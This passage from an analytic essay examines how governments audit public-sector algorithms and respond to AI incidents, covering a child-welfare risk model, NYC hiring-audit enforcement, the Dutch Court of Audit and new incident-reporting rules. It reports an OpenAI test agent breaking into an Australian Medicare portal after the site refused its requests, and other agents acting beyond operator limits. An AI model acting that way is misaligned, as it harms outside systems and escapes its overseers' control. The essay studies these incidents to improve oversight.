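| Cases | 0.3% of 3.9 million | 11,700 |
| Alerts | 5% of 3.9 million | 195,000 |
| Cases caught | 73% of 11,700 | about 8,500 |
| Cases missed | 27% of 11,700 | about 3,200 |
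| Alerts for children who are not cases | 195,000 − 8,500 | about 186,500 |

Only about one in 23 of the children flagged is a case. That is still far better than chance, since about one in 333 children picked at random would be a case. But an official who hears "94%" could easily assume that nearly every alert is right, or that the model misses very few cases.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the 0.94 misleading because the rarity of the event inflates it. Strictly, AUC does not depend on how common the event is, which is why it cannot show how many alerts will be false. If cases were ten times as common, the AUC and the detection rate could stay the same while about one alert in three was right. The two published figures are also consistent with each other. If the scores of both groups of children follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 implies a detection rate of about 70% when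 the system flags 5% of children. The ministry needed someone who could see that both figures were true and that only the second described the alerts its staff would receive.

It also needed people to handle the alerts. If a caseworker spent two hours on each, 195,000 alerts would take 390,000 hours, or a year's work for 260 people at 1,500 hours each. Finishing each monthly list before the next one arrived would take about 3,100 people, though many names would presumably repeat. A ministry with fewer caseworkers could flag fewer children, but would miss more cases. It would also have to keep some staff free for children the model does not flag. Their average risk is low (less than 1 in 1,000), but a caseworker who ignores a teacher's warning because the child has no alert may miss one of the 3,200.

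Some of the other findings required judgement more than arithmetic:

- The model marked children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so the data probably under-represent them.
- Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.
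- Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.
- Predicted risk rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, which led the auditors to call the model a poverty detector.
- The developers left out children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model. The system scores them anyway.

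Scoring children unlike any in the training data is clearly a defect, but the group differences are harder to interpret because a difference in predicted risk is not necessarily an error. Poor families may really lose their children more often, because hardship puts children in danger or because agencies watch poor families more closely. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the family pattern may partly reflect genuine risk. To decide what to do, a ministry would have to compare error rates between groups and talk to caseworkers who know how cases reach the agency.

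Eticas recommended telling every user what the model really predicts, replacing the AUC with the detection rate, and checking how well the model works for each group. It also wanted the agency to record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, and to test whether the model works in new areas. It recommended moving rare but serious signs, such as a mother's drug abuse, from the statistical model to explicit rules.

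Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone adopted the recommendations and assume that the system is still scoring children. The ministry may have fixed everything quietly, but the children's families cannot find out. Because the report is unreleased, the only public account comes from the auditors, whose firm sells audits and who argue that funders should require more of them.

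### A published audit in Brazil

Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The IDB commissioned this audit and published it in full. By 2021 the system had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. It predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, using 24 hours of vital signs and details such as age, sex and length of stay.

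The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed data protection, and analysed 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil. The IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the results by sex and age.

| Patients | Died | Flagged | Share of alerts that were right | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 17.4% | 31.2% | 53.1% | 12 of 235 |
| All women | 12.3% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 11 of 186 |
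| Men aged 18–39 | 14.0% | 19.6% | 67.9% | 1 of 20 |
| Women aged 18–39 | 5.5% | 12.9% | 39.3% | 1 of 12 |

The system flags about twice as many patients as die, which keeps missed deaths low. Medical teams at each hospital choose the cut-off for an alert, and the auditors observed that the cut-off reflected the team's capacity to respond more than any extreme level of risk. The hospitals had therefore dealt, at least roughly, with the staffing problem that the child-welfare alerts raise.

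The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates risk for women aged 18 to 39 and recommended warning hospital staff, but the evidence is thin. The system was right in 19 of its 28 alerts for young men and 11 of its 28 for young women. The 95% intervals, calculated like those for the simulated cyberattack, run from 49% to 82% for the men and from 24% to 58% for the women, so they overlap. The system also raised more false alarms about young women, which is a sign of overestimating their risk. Evidence of underestimation has to come from missed deaths, and the system missed one in each group. The auditors found a similar gap at ages 40 to 59, where the system missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men, but these numbers are small too.

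The IDB published the counts behind the percentages, so a hospital could work out for itself that collecting more records before warning anyone would be a sensible response. Nobody outside can make a similar assessment of the child-welfare model.

Laura's developer took part voluntarily, and the IDB reports that the developer's team learned about possible improvements from the results. This does not show that the developer or any hospital changed anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude from the two cases that whether an audit has any effect depends more on publication than on quality. The cases only weakly support this, because the developer's willingness and the less alarming findings may explain both why the IDB published the Laura audit and why the developer used it.

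### Fewer than twenty in a decade

Published audits like this one are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, but for most, they could not establish who runs them or whether they are still in use.

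The count includes commissioned and independent work but leaves out journalism, advocacy and national readiness studies. Besides Robot Laura, it covers the court-ordered examination in Buenos Aires and a university audit of a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. The university team worked from the published methodology and found contaminated training data. Three Indian studies tested commercial face and speech recognition services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit from Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

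The total depends on what counts as one audit. A Chilean university laboratory has assessed more than a dozen public systems, and Eticas has done thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific. If each system were counted separately, these alone would exceed twenty. The total could also be lower, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the strict total at roughly ten to fifteen but describe only about six published works that clearly qualify as audits. Their paper also doesn't set out a repeatable search procedure, and a count of published work cannot include audits that clients kept private. Eticas has done two of these, the child-welfare audit and an audit of a national job-matching system. Even a total several times larger would be small compared with the number of systems in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the small number of audits more to a lack of funding than to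 a lack of capacity.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has plenty of money, auditors and universities, and since July 2023 it has also required bias audits by law. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

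The audits compare how often different groups succeed. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law.

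Few employers publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the New York record shows that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers. It applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision or overrules other conclusions, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies judge this for themselves. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

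The published audits are also hard to use. The city kept no public collection of them, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many audits lack data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex and all were women who did not advance, the true ratio would be 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

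In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

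The department's staff did not follow its workbook for such reviews, and the department did not consult the city's own technology office, where people could have explained the document. New York therefore failed at the second of the five steps, understanding the document. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the hiring tools where appropriate.

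The city has also been slow to examine its own systems. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on how city agencies use AI. According to Smart Cities Dive, as of April 2026 the city was still developing its process for assessing AI risks, and agencies were not clearly reporting which tools they used.

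### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands gave the work of auditing algorithms to an existing institution, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how ministries spend money and whether their policies work. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (2021) describes the Court's yearly audit of every ministry's annual report, which gave it a regular way to put findings about algorithms before parliament. The Court's report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework for assessing algorithms and included the responsible junior minister's response, followed by the Court's reply.

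The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms used by nine agencies, giving priority to those with the greatest risk and effect on the public. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of them met all the basic requirements, including one that decides whether drivers are medically fit. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly, because it had outsourced the work. The police did not check their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely, for bias. Several of the failures had little to do with AI. For instance, six of the nine agencies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which any competent IT auditor could find.

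The junior minister for digitisation immediately promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict the minister's intentions. The police kept using the Crime Anticipation System for another three and a half years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public list of algorithms, attributes the decision to phase it out from December 2025 to one of the police's own regular evaluations. The entry does not mention the Court, though the Court's finding may have influenced that evaluation.

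In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations about their AI systems to find out how much AI the central government had. All 70 replied, and together they listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, according to the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Only 5% of the 433 appeared in the public register. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was performing as expected, and they had not weighed the risks of more than half of all their systems.

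Organisations have a reason to describe their systems as low risk, because EU law puts extra conditions on high-risk ones. One organisation told the Court that "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems", according to slides by van Noordt (2024). In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still inadequate, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

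Weak algorithms outside the Court's sample can also stay in use for a long time. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate criticised OxRec, which the probation services use about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that OxRec often underestimates the risk of reoffending, particularly for drug users and people with serious mental illness.

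The Court did get further than New York's consumer department. It chose its own cases, examined the systems themselves and received a minister's public response within days. It did not need a new AI agency, and most countries already have a public audit office that could try the same. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains the Dutch framework to audit offices elsewhere. An office that adopts it will still depend on agencies to say which systems they run, and will have to check later whether the agencies have fixed the problems it found.

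## What does a government need in order to respond to an AI incident?

A government can't choose when an AI incident starts, whereas a public audit office can choose its cases and take a year over each. The first official to hear of an incident may be someone who reads a shared mailbox and has never dealt with AI. The response has seven steps, and a hospital whose triage software starts to rank chest pain as a low priority after an update would go through all of them.

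| Step | At the hospital | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nurses notice strange rankings | Staff who know what normal output looks like, and logs of what the software did |
| Notification | The hospital tells the vendor and the health ministry | A known contact point that somebody watches, and a legal deadline |
| Triage | The ministry judges how serious the fault is and who else has it | Technical staff on call, and a list of hospitals that use the software |
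| Containment | Every affected hospital switches the software off | Authority over the software, and a way to work without it |
| Investigation | The vendor traces the fault and the ministry checks the explanation | Saved logs, a copy of the faulty version, and a right to the vendor's records |
| Public account | The ministry tells patients what happened | An official with permission to publish |
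| Changes | The ministry requires a test before each update | Power over rules or contracts, and someone who checks later |

In practice the steps overlap. A hospital that waits for the vendor's diagnosis before switching off the software leaves its patients at risk. But hasty containment can spoil the investigation. If the vendor overwrites the faulty version with a new one, investigators may be unable to reproduce the error.

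Several of these needs cost little to meet, such as a contact point, which is little more than a phone number, an email address and a rota. Authority can be harder to get, even over software the government pays for, if the contract doesn't require the vendor to report faults or hand over records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, wanted stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities.

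### When the AI system is the source

Governments already have an established practice for cyberattacks. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the current American version, which replaced guidance from 2012. In October 2026 three American agencies built on it to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

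The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. Some control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes a payment without permission.

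When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the evidence is split between the victim and the developer. The victim has logs of the requests that reached its server, which may look much like those from any other intrusion. The developer has the record of what the agent was asked to do, what it did and how it reasoned. So the developer may be the only party that knows an AI was involved, and it may be in another country, where the victim's government cannot easily demand records or order a shutdown. There may also be no person who intended the break-in, which would leave investigators without a motive to look for and make it unclear whether anyone had committed a crime.

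Cybersecurity procedures also fit AI incidents imperfectly. More than 400 people attended the NIST workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the report warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. For example, responders often contain an intrusion by disconnecting one machine, but an AI agent may hold passwords for several connected services, and responders would have to cancel those passwords too. Investigators often try to repeat an event to understand it, but an AI system may behave differently the second time.

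This makes the original records especially valuable. Under the October guidance, developers should keep tamper-evident logs, the version of the model involved, and even records of actions that a safeguard blocked. They should also replay the incident against the strengthened controls before restarting the agent, to see whether the controls would catch it.

The guidance is less useful to organisations affected by someone else's agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. By its count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the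 guidance itself confirms that it is mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

The piece also criticises the definition for leaving out agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions. Separating these from other incidents makes sense for a developer that wants to know why its agent misbehaved. But a government that has just received a call cannot yet know whether the agent was hijacked, so it would be unwise to send the two kinds of incident to different offices.

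### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site gives researchers aggregate Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test, and the agent lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files as well as public ones.

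The non-public material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was also no evidence that it had seen individuals' Medicare details.

In late November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, which reconstructed them from those documents. The dates are in Australian eastern time.

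| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email |
| Monday 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real |
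| Tuesday 15 September | They confirm it, and Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About Saturday 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| Thursday 24 September | Albanese announces the breach from New York |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. The rest of his account matches the emails. Information Age reported in September that Services Australia had on 15 September informed the cyber centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, learned of the breach that week and the prime minister's office learned of it at the weekend.

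Albanese said OpenAI's agents might also have interacted with three other government websites, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described those contacts as "entirely normal". But the later reconstruction reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent took only public information there, so both accounts may be accurate about the outcome.

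### Whose delay was it?

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to about 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, which it did by 12 August at the latest. OpenAI then knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it sent the email. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation is partly reasonable, because the company found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, and frequent false alarms would waste agencies' time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within two days of starting to check, and OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Other intruders could have used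 the same weakness until somebody fixed the portal.

The company also chose a poor channel. The mailbox was for outsiders reporting possible flaws, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited one. OpenAI had better contacts. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government heard of the incident, although Altman may not have known of it at the time. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

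The government's failures started before the email. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 83 days, although the agent had triggered refusals on its website before getting in. A small intrusion into an old, low-value system is easy to miss, and other victims of AI agents have also been slow to notice. The TechRadar piece mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. Even so, Australia could have saved the most time by detecting the intrusion sooner. Forwarding the email instantly would have saved nine days, whereas an alert on the portal in June could have saved all 92.

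The email sat in the mailbox for about 35 hours before what Services Australia calls a "daily sweep". Staff started assessing the report on Friday afternoon but did not start testing the claim until Monday, even though the agency has a 24-hour security operations centre. ASD learned of the breach on Tuesday, but the AI Safety Institute and the official who coordinates the national response to cyber incidents did not hear of it until about four days later.

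None of this made much difference to the harm, because the agent had finished months before, but it would matter in an ongoing incident. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between somebody finding a software weakness and somebody exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is right, a report of a serious flaw should not sit unopened for 35 hours, whoever sends it.

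### The government's review

Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies had the facts and the expertise, but several were examining their own conduct, and Services Australia's conduct needed the most explanation.

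On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the findings, for reasons that Albanese suggested had to do with national security. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out three of the recommendations:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with a time limit, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.
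- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law, possibly including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

The government also plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies, while the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

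Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about an incident that only it knows of, such as the Medicare breach. Protection for prompt reports would reduce that fear, but too much protection would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing early. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. One compromise would be to protect the report but not the carelessness that led to the incident. Prosecutors could then still build a case from other evidence, though the developer may hold nearly all of it.

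Existing criminal law had little effect in this case. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, but the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The taskforce was supposed to consider whether to refer the matter to the police. On 10 November, journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not directly answer.

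Some changes did not have to wait for legislation. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer, better-protected platform. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the home affairs department separately advised agencies to fix basic security first, and told them they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. Information Age describes the portal as a dated legacy system, which supports that advice.

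### Strong agencies that nobody told

Australia was better prepared than most countries. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The country also had a new AI Safety Institute in its industry department. Defence minister Richard Marles said that the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But his portfolio includes ASD, and outsiders cannot check his summary against the review because it has not been published.

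Even if Marles is right, skilled central agencies could not respond to an incident they had not heard about. The failure came at the first of the five steps, getting the document to a responsible office. The AI Safety Institute, which was probably the body best able to judge the significance of an agent ignoring a refusal, was among the last to find out.

Strong agencies still helped in this case. Once OpenAI's email reached Services Australia's specialists, they quickly confirmed the weakness and could call on ASD for the forensic investigation. A country without such staff might have been unable to tell whether the weakness was real. In October, after researchers used AI to find critical flaws in a popular programming language, the government quickly contained the problem on systems it controlled, taking down several of its websites and urgently patching them.

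One minor incident also doesn't show how the agencies would handle a serious one. If an agent had disrupted hospital computers, the hospitals would have noticed at once and might well have called ASD, bypassing the mailbox. The Medicare breach tested the response to an incident that was hard to notice, the kind for which a government depends most on the developer and on its own monitoring.

An earlier audit found a different weakness at Services Australia, which was not well placed to keep services running or recover after a major breach. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" in June 2024, according to GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO records that Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The Medicare breach interrupted nothing, so we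 cannot tell from it whether the agency carried them out. ANAO also reported that 82% of federal bodies of one main type said they had an incident response plan. The bodies assessed themselves, and even those with a plan may not check their mailbox on a Saturday.

### Who has to report, and how fast

Cybersecurity laws usually require the victim to report an attack. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, for instance, requires operators to report an attack with a significant impact within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. Such a rule doesn't help when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, so newer AI laws put the duty to report on the developer.

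| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time allowed after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | CAISI and the National Security Agency | Voluntary |
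| Australia's planned law | AI companies | Not settled | Not settled |

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or welfare, to report to national authorities within 15 days at most. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

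SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the seven or eight weeks before the discovery, because a deadline that starts when a company notices an incident gives it no reason to look harder. Earlier discovery requires a duty to monitor, which the security controls that Australia is considering might include.

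A company can also dispute when it discovered an incident. OpenAI might have claimed that it had only a suspicion in August and a confirmed incident in September. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity addresses this by requiring an early warning within 24 hours, which can be wrong or incomplete, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Australia could copy this approach, which would also have weakened OpenAI's explanation that it was still validating the facts.

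How the laws define an incident matters more than their reporting deadlines, because the laws now in force would probably not have required a report about the Medicare portal. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent copying internal file names from a statistics website fits none of these categories. The AI Act also defines a serious incident mostly by grave harm. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but the portal breach caused little damage, and the Act may not cover models still in testing.

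A report under either law would have gone to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, and the Australian government would have seen it only if somebody passed it on. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies still decide whether to disclose incidents to Australia, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Under the October guidance in the United States, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but the guidance is voluntary.

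High thresholds keep trivial reports from burying the important ones. But an incident with minor consequences can still reveal something serious, in this case that an agent would break into a government website to finish a research task. Recommendation 3 in Australia would cover such behaviour whether or not it caused harm.

The offices that receive these reports vary in their ability to use them. The AI Office's small safety staff also has to enforce the rest of the Act's rules on advanced models. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and would probably need outside help to interpret an account of a model deceiving its developer. CAISI has suitable experts, but few of them. In Australia, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where such experts were in the government's plans.

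The number of staff needed depends on who has to report incidents. The 30 or so accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October come to about two a week. The Mitiga executive's tally of more than 80 would come to about five a week. A few specialists could read that many if one of them was always on call and knew whom to phone at ASD and at the affected agency. If every hospital and welfare office also had to report faults in its software, there could be thousands of reports, and the office receiving them would need its own triage system.

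## How much of this capacity do governments have, and can it be measured?

Nobody has yet measured how often governments act on findings and then check that the action was carried out. The published measures mostly record whether a law, an office or a strategy exists, and even by that standard many governments, including those of rich countries, lack important parts. Australia would have scored well on most checklists before the Medicare breach because it had the right agencies.

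### Twenty-four countries

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on every indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). An S or an A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

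The researchers used only public evidence. They assessed laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026, and counted actions such as investigations and exercises from January 2024 to that date.

| Dimension | Ratings at S or A | Most common arrangement (countries) | Least common arrangement (countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16) | Resources and implementation capacity (7) |
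| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by companies (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
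| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The percentages are shares of ratings, not of countries. The institutions dimension has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings on it, and about 49 of those were an S or an A.

Governments seem to be better at writing standards and attending meetings than at turning findings into action. Part of this gap is probably real, since standards cost less than staff, but part of it comes from the criteria, which are stricter for some indicators than for others. A country earns an A for standard-setting if it has published a national AI standard, takes part in the relevant international committee and has, for example, a public work plan. The standard can be an exact copy of an international one, so a country could get this A even if nobody in its government had ever tested a model.

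An A for implementation capacity requires a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and at least one of four supporting arrangements, such as a dedicated budget or a public register of systems. An S also requires a published inspection of the government's AI work and public evidence that somebody acted on the recommendations. This added requirement comes closer than any other criterion to the last of the five steps, checking that an action took place and worked.

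Grades based on public evidence can understate a country's capacity. For an A in incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of incidents that the authorities handled, so a confidential system that works well would not qualify. General cybersecurity rules and channels that don't mention AI don't count either, so a country whose CERT would deal competently with a rogue AI agent gets no credit for that ability unless it is documented.

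The same method can also overstate a country's capacity. Evidence of safety testing includes reports that companies publish about their own models, so the home of a large AI developer can score well without any government testers. A country can also get credit for an institution that no longer publishes its assessments. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, but anything it had published since January 2024 still counted in August. The cutoff came ten days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, so the researchers could not have considered the government's response.

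The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and only three from lower-income groups: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The researchers report that these three are about as ready overall as the upper-middle-income group, but each country accounts for a third of that result, and India has a far larger technology industry than most countries at its income level. The researchers chose countries partly for how much public information was available, which probably left out the governments with the least capacity. The conference warns against applying the results to other countries.

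Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Everyone in the writing group came from the conference or a Chinese institution, and the contributors included Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud as well as the British Standards Institution. Several indicators reward registration or official approval of AI systems, which favours countries that regulate this way, as China does, over those that rely more on courts or voluntary agreements. The report does not rank countries, however, and it publishes its criteria in full, so a sceptical team elsewhere could repeat the exercise.

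### Sixteen late governments in the EU

The EU offers a simpler measure, because the AI Act required all 27 member states to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. The first takes enforcement action against AI systems, and the second approves and monitors the bodies that certify them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that, a month after the deadline, the European Commission's official list showed a supervisor for only seven of the 27.

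The number of EU member states that have designated their authorities under the AI Act has risen slowly. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* gives nine for early 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both authorities, 12 with a proposal or a single authority, and six with nothing. By 9 November, six still had no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico. That leaves 11 of the 27 with a final designation, 15 months after the deadline.

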